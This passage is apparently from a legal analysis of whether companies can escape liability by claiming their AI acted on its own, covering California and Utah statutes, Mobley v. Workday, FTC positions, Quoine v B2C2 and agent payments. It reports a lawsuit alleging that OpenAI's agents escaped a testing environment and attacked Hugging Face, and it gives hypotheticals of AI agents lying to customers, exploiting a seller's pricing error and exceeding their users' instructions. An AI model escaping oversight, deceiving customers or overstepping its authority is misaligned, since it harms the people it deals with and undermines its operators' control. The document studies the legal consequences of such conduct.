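Some AI developers may face strict liability under other rules, such as those for defective products. Section 1714.46 also applies in those lawsuits, but it doesn't create the liability. A developer can still argue that the product had no defect.

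The Children's Advocacy Institute compared the bill to the rule that a negligent owner of a dangerous dog can't blame the dog. The comparison explains the ban well, but it is slightly awkward for supporters who denied that the bill imposed strict liability, because the Assembly privacy committee lists owners of dangerous animals among the people who can be liable without being careless.

TechNet may have been more accurate about the number of lawsuits. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought that removing a defense might improve plaintiffs' chances and encourage more people to sue. The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted less litigation, because companies would no longer file motions and appeals over an unsettled question. Neither estimated the number of cases. Both effects will presumably be small if the defense was as weak as the Assembly's staff believed.

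### Utah's rule for consumer protection cases

Utah got there first, with the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), also known as Senate Bill 149. The rule is now section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter. A company accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws has no defense in the fact that generative AI did any of the following:

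- "made the violative statement", as when a travel agency's chatbot advertises a discount that does not exist;
- "undertook the violative act", as when the chatbot charges a customer for insurance that she never agreed to buy;
- "was used in furtherance of the violation", as when an employee has the chatbot send false "going out of business" messages to a thousand customers.

A company that relies on either of the first two facts is making an autonomy claim in its simplest form. Relying on the third is not really an autonomy claim, because a human planned the deception and used the AI to carry it out.

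Utah's rule is much narrower than California's because it applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection administers and enforces. If a delivery robot injures someone in Utah and the victim sues for negligence, the rule doesn't apply, and the robot's owner can still try to argue that the robot acted on its own. Utah made a separate rule for criminal cases in the same 2024 bill.

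Utah's rule also covers fewer kinds of AI than California's. In 2024 it applied to systems that learn from data, interact with a person through text, audio or images, and produce unscripted, humanlike output with little or no human oversight. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) repealed the original section and replaced it with one limited to AI "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". A program that writes a false advertisement at an employee's request arguably met the 2024 definition, but probably does not meet the current one. California's definition would clearly cover it. A 2026 amendment to Utah's rule changed only a cross-reference.

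Within its limits, Utah's rule is easier to apply than California's. The legislature did not use the word "autonomously" or mention causation, so a judge need not decide whether the AI's behavior was a superseding cause. The judge only has to find that the company is using the AI as an excuse.

Utah's law also bars a seller from blaming the AI, but may still let it deny that a violation took place. A seller commits one of the deceptive practices listed in the 2024 bill only by acting "knowingly or intentionally". Suppose the travel agency's chatbot invents the discount and nobody at the agency finds out until a customer complains. The agency can't avoid liability by saying that the chatbot made the statement, but it may be able to argue that it did not knowingly mislead anyone. The division could reply that the list does not limit the law's general ban on deceptive practices, and that the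 agency knew once the customer had complained.

Telling customers that they are talking to an AI does not shield a company from liability when the AI violates consumer protection laws. The summary at the top of the 2024 bill describes liability for such violations "if not properly disclosed", but the rule itself contains no such condition. The 2025 act created a safe harbor for companies whose AI clearly identifies itself throughout a conversation, but it covers only penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for breaking the chapter's disclosure rules. A company is still exposed to liability if its chatbot identifies itself as an AI and then quotes a false price.

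### Lawsuits so far

No court appears to have applied either statute yet, and no party appears to have relied on one in a pleading. Neither statute creates a new right to sue, so a plaintiff has little reason to cite it until the defendant blames the AI. A defendant with a good lawyer will avoid blaming the AI explicitly and will argue about foreseeability instead.

The closest case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta announced on November 16, 2026 (Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta is suing under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance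 laws.

Bonta's complaint attacks the autonomy claim before OpenAI can make it in court. It dismisses talk of "'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If Bonta can prove this, he may not need section 1714.46, since OpenAI would struggle to show that the attack was unforeseeable even on the narrow reading.

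If OpenAI blames the agents, the court may first have to decide whether the section applies. The section covers AI that has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the People of California, but the attack was on a private company. Bonta could reply that a public nuisance harms the public by definition.

Four nonprofit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of "loss of control" events in which their models "acted without human intervention". Section 1714.46 restricts only what defendants may assert, so the nonprofits can claim that the models acted on their own, but the companies can't use that claim as a defense.

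## Workday and the FTC: automated decisions under discrimination and consumer law

Section 1714.46 is useful only against a defendant who blames its AI. Workday, whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers, does nearly the opposite in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination lawsuit in a California federal court. It says that its software decides nothing and that its customers choose whom to reject, while the plaintiffs argue that the software makes decisions.

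### Derek Mobley's job applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One of the jobs matched the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. For another, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no human read the application.

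Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), issued on July 12, allowed much of the rewritten complaint to proceed.

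US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentionally treating someone worse because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, which is using a practice that puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage. For example, a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 50 kilograms may exclude most women even if nobody intends to. A plaintiff alleging disparate impact doesn't have to prove intent, but does have to identify the practice and show both the disparity and that the practice caused it. The employer can then try to justify the practice.

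Lin dismissed the disparate treatment claims because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Knowing that the tools had a discriminatory effect would not have been enough. She let the disparate impact claims proceed, which do not require that any human intended the result.

### Why Workday could be liable as an agent

Workday argued that the federal laws did not cover it because they apply to employers and employment agencies, and it was only a software vendor. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. But Congress defined "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. In Lin's view, a company is such an agent if an employer has handed it a function that employers traditionally perform, and rejecting job applicants is one of those functions.

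The next question was how far Workday's software took part in the decision. Mobley alleged that it was, in Lin's words, "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth", but was recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin's 2024 order and a 2025 order give several points of comparison.

| What the software does | Is the vendor the employer's agent? |
|---|---|
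| Emails a rejection that the employer has already decided on | No |
| Sorts applicants by birth date so that the employer can drop everyone over forty | No |
| Rates an applicant's skills as a "low" match and reports this to the employer | Possibly |
| Rejects applicants automatically | Yes, if Mobley's allegations are true |

The more an employer delegates to the software, the more likely the vendor is to be liable. A hiring vendor that boasts of its software's independence therefore helps the plaintiff, whereas Air Canada would have gained from a ruling that its chatbot was independent. Workday had already done some of this by promising on its website to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", which Mobley quoted in his complaint.

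Lin also refused to treat software differently from human decision-makers, because she thought doing so "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She pointed to a 1982 ruling against a company that administered an employer's retirement plan and calculated benefits from mortality tables that favored men. Under Workday's argument, that company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

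At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know this would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that accepting Workday's position would let companies avoid liability by saying they had handed the decision to someone else, "or here, artificial intelligence". Workday wanted Congress to deal with any gap, but Lin thought Congress had already done so by including agents in the law.

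Lin's distinction between participating in a decision and carrying out an employer's criteria is harder to apply to machine learning than to a spreadsheet. Mobley alleges that one Workday tool detects which candidates an employer disfavors and then recommends similar candidates less often. Workday might argue that the tool only reproduces the customer's preferences, but no customer wrote those preferences down as criteria, and many would deny having them. Lin has left the question of whose preferences drive the results for a later stage of the case.

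### The vendor is the agent, not the software

The agent in Lin's ruling is Workday, a company that can be sued and pay damages. The software is the means by which Workday does the job its customers gave it. Some of Lin's phrases could give the impression that she made the software an agent, such as her statement that the statutes do not distinguish between "an automated agent versus a live human one". She was clearer in June 2026, when she described the actor as "Workday, through its algorithmic decision-making tools", as quoted in Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

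Workday therefore can't argue that the software exceeded its authority, an argument it might have if the software were the agent. The ruling is poor support for the idea that AI agents are agents in the legal sense.

The June 2026 ruling also made it harder for Workday to shift responsibility to employers. Workday argued that, under California's discrimination law, it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. As Maatman and colleagues explain, an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities the law regulates.

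The 2024 order starts from the principle that an employer can't escape liability by delegating its hiring. A lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) similarly warns that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the employment discrimination laws, will hold employers liable for their vendors' mistakes.

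### The age discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied for jobs through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020 onward and "were denied employment recommendations". In a collective action, people with similar claims sue together, but each has to opt in.

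Workday replied that it does not recommend anybody, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Software can take part in a decision even if it cannot reject anyone without an employer's involvement. If that view prevails, a vendor can't avoid liability merely by leaving the final step to a recruiter. The collective excludes applicants screened only by criteria that the employer chose.

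The order gives little indication of whether Mobley will win, because at that stage a plaintiff needs only to plausibly allege that the members' claims are similar, and the only consequence is that the members receive notice of the lawsuit. Workday had warned that notice might lead to "hundreds of millions" of claims, since employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications. More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit.

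In March 2026 Lin also rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments in that round "sketchy". That seems too harsh for this argument, because the full benches of two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have accepted it. Their rulings do not bind a judge in California, but the argument could matter on appeal.

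Workday is now trying to break up the group. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to decertify the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and makes several points about the evidence:

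- Nothing shows that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined.
- The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

These arguments threaten the plaintiffs' case more than Workday's claim to be only a vendor, because even an agent is not liable for disparate impact if its tool made no difference. The comparison of employers is suggestive but weak by itself, since most applications for most jobs fail, and a tool could lower older applicants' success rate without changing what a typical rejection looks like. Workday also says its technology considers only qualifications and that it tests its products for bias. Lin will hear both motions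 on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Connecticut has a more direct rule. Since October 1, 2026, its Senate Bill 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer there can't defend itself by saying that the software rejected the applicant. Such a ban would not affect Workday's main argument, that human recruiters are to blame.

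### The FTC on "rogue" AI

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also thinks companies should answer for what their software does. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he criticized people who describe AI agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said that if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) summarized his message as a warning that human operators are accountable.

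An AI system is easiest to compare to a tool when it does what someone told it to do, but a defendant who claims the system acted on its own denies that it did. Ferguson seems to think that a general instruction can be enough to make developers liable. He suggested that they should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test results in a hack, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. He was presumably thinking of OpenAI's agents, which had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

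On September 30 a senior FTC official said the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. It planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives, including those at METR, a research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used for independent investigations of security incidents. The official said Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, and that the attack made the matter more urgent. The Milwaukee Sun called this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents, but an investigation is not an accusation of lawbreaking.

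### Deception and unfairness without intent

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and does not mention intent. The usual remedy is an order to stop, which protects future customers, who would lose the same amount whether the seller lied or made an honest mistake. So if a hotel chain's chatbot invents a refund policy, the chain may have deceived its guests even though no employee knew. Section 5 thus reaches nearly the same result as Utah's consumer protection rule without a special provision for AI.

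A company's knowledge can still matter when the FTC seeks money. To collect civil penalties for breaking one of its consumer protection rules, for example, the agency must show that the company knew its conduct was prohibited, or that the circumstances imply it knew.

The FTC also has to prove more than a bad outcome. A practice is deceptive if the company made a statement, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

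- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

These conditions could be hard to meet in a case about Hugging Face. The agents attacked a company, so the FTC would need to show that consumers were harmed too, perhaps because the attack exposed their data. A deception case might be easier. AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards at the White House on September 29, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can enforce such commitments. If a company publicly promises to contain its agents and then doesn't try, it has misled people through its own statement, regardless of what the agents did.

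### The Rytr dissent

Ferguson was much more protective of AI companies two years earlier. In September 2024, when Lina Khan chaired the FTC, the agency accused Rytr, a small AI company, of breaking Section 5 by acting unfairly and by giving others the means to deceive. Rytr sold more than 40 writing tools, one of which drafted customer reviews from a user's prompts. The FTC said that this tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Rytr settled the case.

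Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, objected in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), and his colleague Melissa Holyoak also dissented. They argued that Rytr itself had told consumers nothing false. Nelson Mullins's *Rytr or Wrong* quotes their reply that the same accusation would be "true of an almost unlimited number of products", including pencils and paper. They also doubted that anyone had been harmed. According to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, Holyoak saw no evidence that users had posted the drafts, and some people might want help writing an honest review.

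In December 2025, the FTC under Ferguson set aside the Rytr order. It followed the dissent's reasoning that Section 5 does not ban a product "merely because someone might use it to deceive someone else" (quoted in Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*, 2026).

Ferguson's two positions are compatible because in both cases he would blame whoever used the tool. Rytr's customers would have chosen whether to post a false review, and the FTC had not shown that any did. OpenAI ran its own agents, and they attacked a real company. Two days after his Rytr dissent, Ferguson said the FTC should act against companies that themselves use AI to deceive, for instance with a video that misrepresents a product (*Ferguson ICPEN Remarks*, 2024).

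An AI agent that one company builds and another uses is a harder case. Suppose a furniture shop tells its AI sales agent to increase revenue, and the agent tells customers that a sofa is the last one when the warehouse is full of them. The shop has probably deceived its customers, since it put the agent in front of them and the statement was false. The developer can cite the Rytr dissent and argue that the developer itself told those customers nothing. But the dissent was about people who buy software and might decide to lie with it, and here neither the shop nor the developer decided to lie. Lin might ask how much of the selling the shop had delegated to the developer's software. Her ruling in *Mobley*, however, depended on the words "any agent" in the employment laws, and Section 5 has no equivalent wording.

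## Quoine v B2C2: contracts made by software without a human decision

Besides misleading customers, an AI sales agent can make a terrible deal for its owner, who may then say that no human agreed to it. This is the autonomy claim applied to contracts. The best-known judgment on such deals is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), about cryptocurrency trades that computer programs made at roughly 250 times the market price. The programs followed fixed rules, but the judges still disagreed about whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. That question is even harder when the software is a language model.

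### A password change and thirteen trades

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also traded there itself so that customers would always have somebody to buy from or sell to. One of its executives estimated that it made 98% of the trades made for this purpose on the exchange. A program set Quoine's prices using prices from other exchanges.

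On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords of several critical systems but neglected to update this program. The program could no longer receive outside prices, so it stopped placing orders. The existing offers ran out, and by April 19 very little ether was for sale.

B2C2, a trading firm, also used software to trade on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed nearly all of it. The software calculated its prices from other traders' orders, so Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling each ether when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

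Two other customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. To check whether they could repay their loans, Quoine's system estimated the cost of buying the ether back. With so few offers left, the estimate was very high, so the system flagged both customers as at risk of default and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when it would have received about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

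The next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades that day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because a filled order was "irreversible" under Quoine's terms.

### Unilateral mistake

Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. Under this doctrine, a court can release someone from a contract if they made a serious mistake about it and the other party knew or, in some cases, should have known. In 2005, for example, the same court released an online shop that had listed laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854. The buyers had realized the price was an error and ordered in bulk.

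Singapore has two versions of the doctrine:

- Under the common law version, the other party must actually have known of the mistake, and the mistake must concern a term of the contract. The contract is then void. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge.
- Under the version from equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfairness, it is enough that the other party should have known. But that party must also have behaved unconscionably.

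The law distinguishes a mistake about the terms of a deal from a mistake about its background. In an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought oats and later complained that they were new. The judges said that a buyer who assumes oats are old must keep them if the seller never promised old ones.

### The majority's test

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2. They first decided that the trades were contracts even though no human had known about them in advance. An English court had reached a similar conclusion in 2007 about insurance policies that software issued automatically under criteria the insurers had chosen.

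Quoine asked the judges to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, where nobody would have knowingly paid 250 times the market price. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave no human a chance to look at the terms.

The majority looked at what the programmer knew instead. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so Boonen had settled in advance how it would respond to an empty market. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that an offer at the fallback price "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

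The programmer's knowledge is relevant from the writing of the program until the contract is made. A programmer who later discovers a fault at the exchange and leaves the program running to exploit that fault can't rely on having been innocent when writing the code.

Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had never considered what would happen to customers trading with borrowed money. To know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". His email did not help Quoine because it showed only what he knew after the trades.

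The majority also thought that the two customers, Pulsar and Tomita, had been mistaken in assuming that the exchange would work properly, not mistaken about a contract term. The programs had traded exactly as their designers intended. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, but it defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin in trust for B2C2.

Under this test, Boonen awkwardly benefited from not having thought very hard about who might pay 10 bitcoin for an ether. A more careful programmer who considered the possible causes, concluded that only a malfunction could explain such a trade, and kept the price anyway would have been in a weaker position. It can be enough to show what someone should have known, rather than what they actually knew. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Quoine would also have had to prove unconscionable conduct.

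### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the common law version of the doctrine did not apply, but would have adapted the equitable version. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The only plausible explanation was a serious malfunction, and Boonen had recognized that as soon as he looked into the trades.

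Mance thought the majority ignored the evidence that usually matters most. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a court will ask whether the buyer knew the going rate and so must have noticed the mistake. The majority instead asked what Boonen had believed, months earlier, about every trade that might take place at his fallback price. Few programmers will fail that test, so traders can keep windfalls from software trades that they would have lost if people had agreed the trades directly. Mance wrote that "[c]omputers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them have not agreed to be bound by the results of an obvious breakdown.

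There are also good arguments for letting the trades stand. Traders need to know that their purchases are final, since they may resell what they bought within minutes. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin it had bought. Quoine had also caused the problem, and an exchange that can reverse trades resulting from its own errors has less reason to prevent those errors. Mance answered that a mouse could have caused the same breakdown by eating a cable. He added that nobody had shown that cancelling the trades would hurt B2C2 or anyone else.

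Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 had done nothing to earn 3,000 bitcoin. But the majority's test may produce fewer disputes when a price is merely surprising. If ether sold at twice the usual price during a market panic, the buyer might blame a malfunction, and under Mance's test a court would have to decide how a reasonable trader would interpret the panic.

### When nobody wrote the offer

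The majority stressed that its test was for deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for an AI that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

The crucial difference between Boonen's program and a language model is probably that Boonen typed the number 10 into his program, while nobody types in a language model's offers. Determinism itself probably matters less, because a company can configure a language model to give nearly the same answer every time it receives the same prompt.

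Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent offers 500 cases of olive oil to a restaurant chain but mistakenly quotes the price of one bottle as the price of a case. The chain's AI agent accepts within seconds. The wholesaler wants to cancel, so a court has to decide whether the chain knew about the mistake.

| Whose knowledge counts | Likely result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who trained the chain's AI model | The chain keeps the bargain | The developer knows nothing about individual sales, so the doctrine would almost never apply |
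| The manager who gave the agent its task | The chain keeps the bargain, unless the manager told the agent to look for pricing errors | An instruction to "buy cheaply" reveals very little |
| The employee who supervises the agent | Depends on whether the employee saw the price before the agent accepted | A chain with no supervisor never learns of a mistake |
| A reasonable buyer who saw the terms | The wholesaler can cancel | Courts must decide how strange a price has to be |

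The manager is the nearest equivalent to Boonen, because the manager's instructions are the closest thing to a program that anyone at the chain wrote. The trial judge in *Quoine* said that the relevant knowledge for a kitchen blender is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, whereas for trading software it is the programmer's. Someone who gives an AI agent a goal is partly like the blender's user and partly like the programmer, but may have much less idea of what the result will be.

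The supervisor's knowledge already matters under the majority's test, which covers anyone "running the algorithm" up to the time of the contract. This could discourage supervision, because the chain may lose the oil if an employee notices the price and lets the purchase go ahead, but could keep it if nobody had looked. A court might call a deliberate decision not to look willful blindness, but most companies can say they automated purchasing to save time.

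Asking what a reasonable buyer would have known seems best for language models, since the answer doesn't depend on who was watching. It also makes better use of the records that AI agents leave. For example, the chain's agent might write in its log that the price is probably an error and that it should accept before the wholesaler notices. In law, software can't know anything, so the note may not count under the majority's test unless a human read it in time. It would be good evidence under Mance's test that the mistake was obvious.

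US law may already be closer to Mance's view. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake seriously affects the deal, and either the other party "had reason to know of the mistake" or enforcement would be unconscionable. This doesn't apply if the mistaken party bore the risk of the mistake. The wholesaler would therefore not have to prove that anyone at the restaurant chain had noticed the error. But the chain could reply that a company that lets an AI agent set its prices accepts the risk of errors.

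### US statutes on automated contracts

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to act without human review, so the term does not imply that software is an agent in the legal sense.

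The drafters considered AI in their official comment, predicting that electronic agents might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically" and suggesting that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. A company therefore can't escape a contract merely by showing that no human approved it.

Section 10 deals mainly with human errors. If a person types 100 instead of 10 while ordering from an automated website, and the website offers no chance to prevent or correct the error, the person can cancel. To cancel, they must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A contract can't take this right away.

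The right probably doesn't extend to someone whose AI agent placed the wrong order, since the section refers to an error "made by the individual". The person might argue that the error was their own badly worded instruction. If that fails, section 10 refers the dispute to other law, including the law of mistake, and the court must again decide whose knowledge counts.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable. A defendant could try to use that condition to argue that a language model's strange offer was not its own, but it would have to explain why it had let the model make offers.

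### The UN model law

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that addresses that argument directly, and it published the text with a guide the next year (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unlike the Singapore majority's test, it expressly covers non-deterministic systems.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the actions are attributed to whoever "uses the system for that purpose", and that person can't deny that attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". Article 10 adds that using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone for breaking a legal rule. Together these articles bar a defence in contract law that rests merely on the claim that the system acted on its own, much as California's statute does when someone sues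 over harm.

The commission considered a rule for determining a user's state of mind. One suggestion was to infer that state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which somebody put the system into operation. The commission eventually left the matter to judges.

Article 8, which countries can choose to omit, gives the user a way out. The other party can't rely on a system's action if two conditions are met:

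- The user "could not reasonably have expected the action".
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The olive oil wholesaler would have a good case under article 8. It could not reasonably have expected its agent to confuse bottles with cases, at least if the agent had worked well before, and a restaurant chain should recognize an absurd price for olive oil. The result would be less certain in *Quoine*. B2C2 would have known that something was wrong if anyone there had been watching, but article 8 does not specify whether a court should assume that someone was. The article also applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 could have pointed to the term that made trades irreversible.

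Companies can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance on what happens when their software makes a mistake. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of May 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* that the European Commission was considering whether to bring the UN model law into EU law or rely on recommendations and voluntary terms.

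### Purchases by consumer AI agents

If an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the consumer's contract with the shop may still be valid, so the consumer may ask the bank for the money back instead. US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorized payments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) puts the usual limits at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the customer notifies the bank properly. But a payment the consumer never wanted may still count as authorized.

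Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, generally treats a payment as authorized if the consumer gave the payer access to the account. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, this is true even if an agent does something the consumer did not intend. The consumer can tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission, but this only affects later payments.

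An AI agent's lack of legal personhood is unlikely to help the consumer under Regulation E, which defines an unauthorized transfer as one made by "a person other than the consumer" without authority. If the software is not a person, the bank can argue that the consumer made the payment using a tool. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the bank can argue that the consumer gave that company access.

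Fraud may be different. If a criminal steals card details from an AI agent and uses them, the bank should treat the payments as it would after any other card theft. If a fake shop tricks the agent into paying, the payment is harder to classify, because the agent had permission to use the card.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct certain errors, including an "incorrect" transfer, as Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) notes. But if an agent orders twenty lamps instead of two, the bank has transferred the correct amount for twenty lamps. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that consumers have no right under the regulation to dispute such a purchase, or one at a price a human would have recognized as a mistake. The paper recommends that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the regulation, update it.

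Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. Under Regulation Z, a payment is authorized if the person or agent who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, though this doesn't help if the seller sends exactly what the agent ordered.

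No US court or regulator appears to have decided how these rules apply to AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association says their application is uncertain. Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" and expects more trouble between users and the companies whose agents make the payments. Goodwin's reading fits the wording of Regulation E better, but a regulator could still change the rule.

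Better records would help resolve some disputes, although even perfect proof that an agent disobeyed its user does not determine who should pay. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Google has designed a payment protocol that records what each participant was shown, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that the protocol does not help when an agent buys something the user did not approve.

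An enforcement attorney from New York told the panel that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This seems sensible when the software is at fault, because the provider can improve it and the shopper can't. In California, the provider could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted autonomously. The shopper would still need a valid claim against the provider, and the provider's terms of service might limit that claim.

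The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, which would apply a year after entering into force and allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that article 26 covers contracts made by consumers' AI agents and would require control settings and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Such settings might prevent some unwanted purchases but would not by themselves determine who pays for the rest. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

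## Automated driving: where the law accepts that the machine was in control

Automated driving is the main field in which legislators have accepted a form of the autonomy claim. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a motorist will probably soon be able to defeat a criminal charge by arguing that the car was driving itself. The law is much harsher when a car still needs someone to watch the road, and US prosecutors have won convictions against two people in that role after fatal crashes.

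### The user-in-charge

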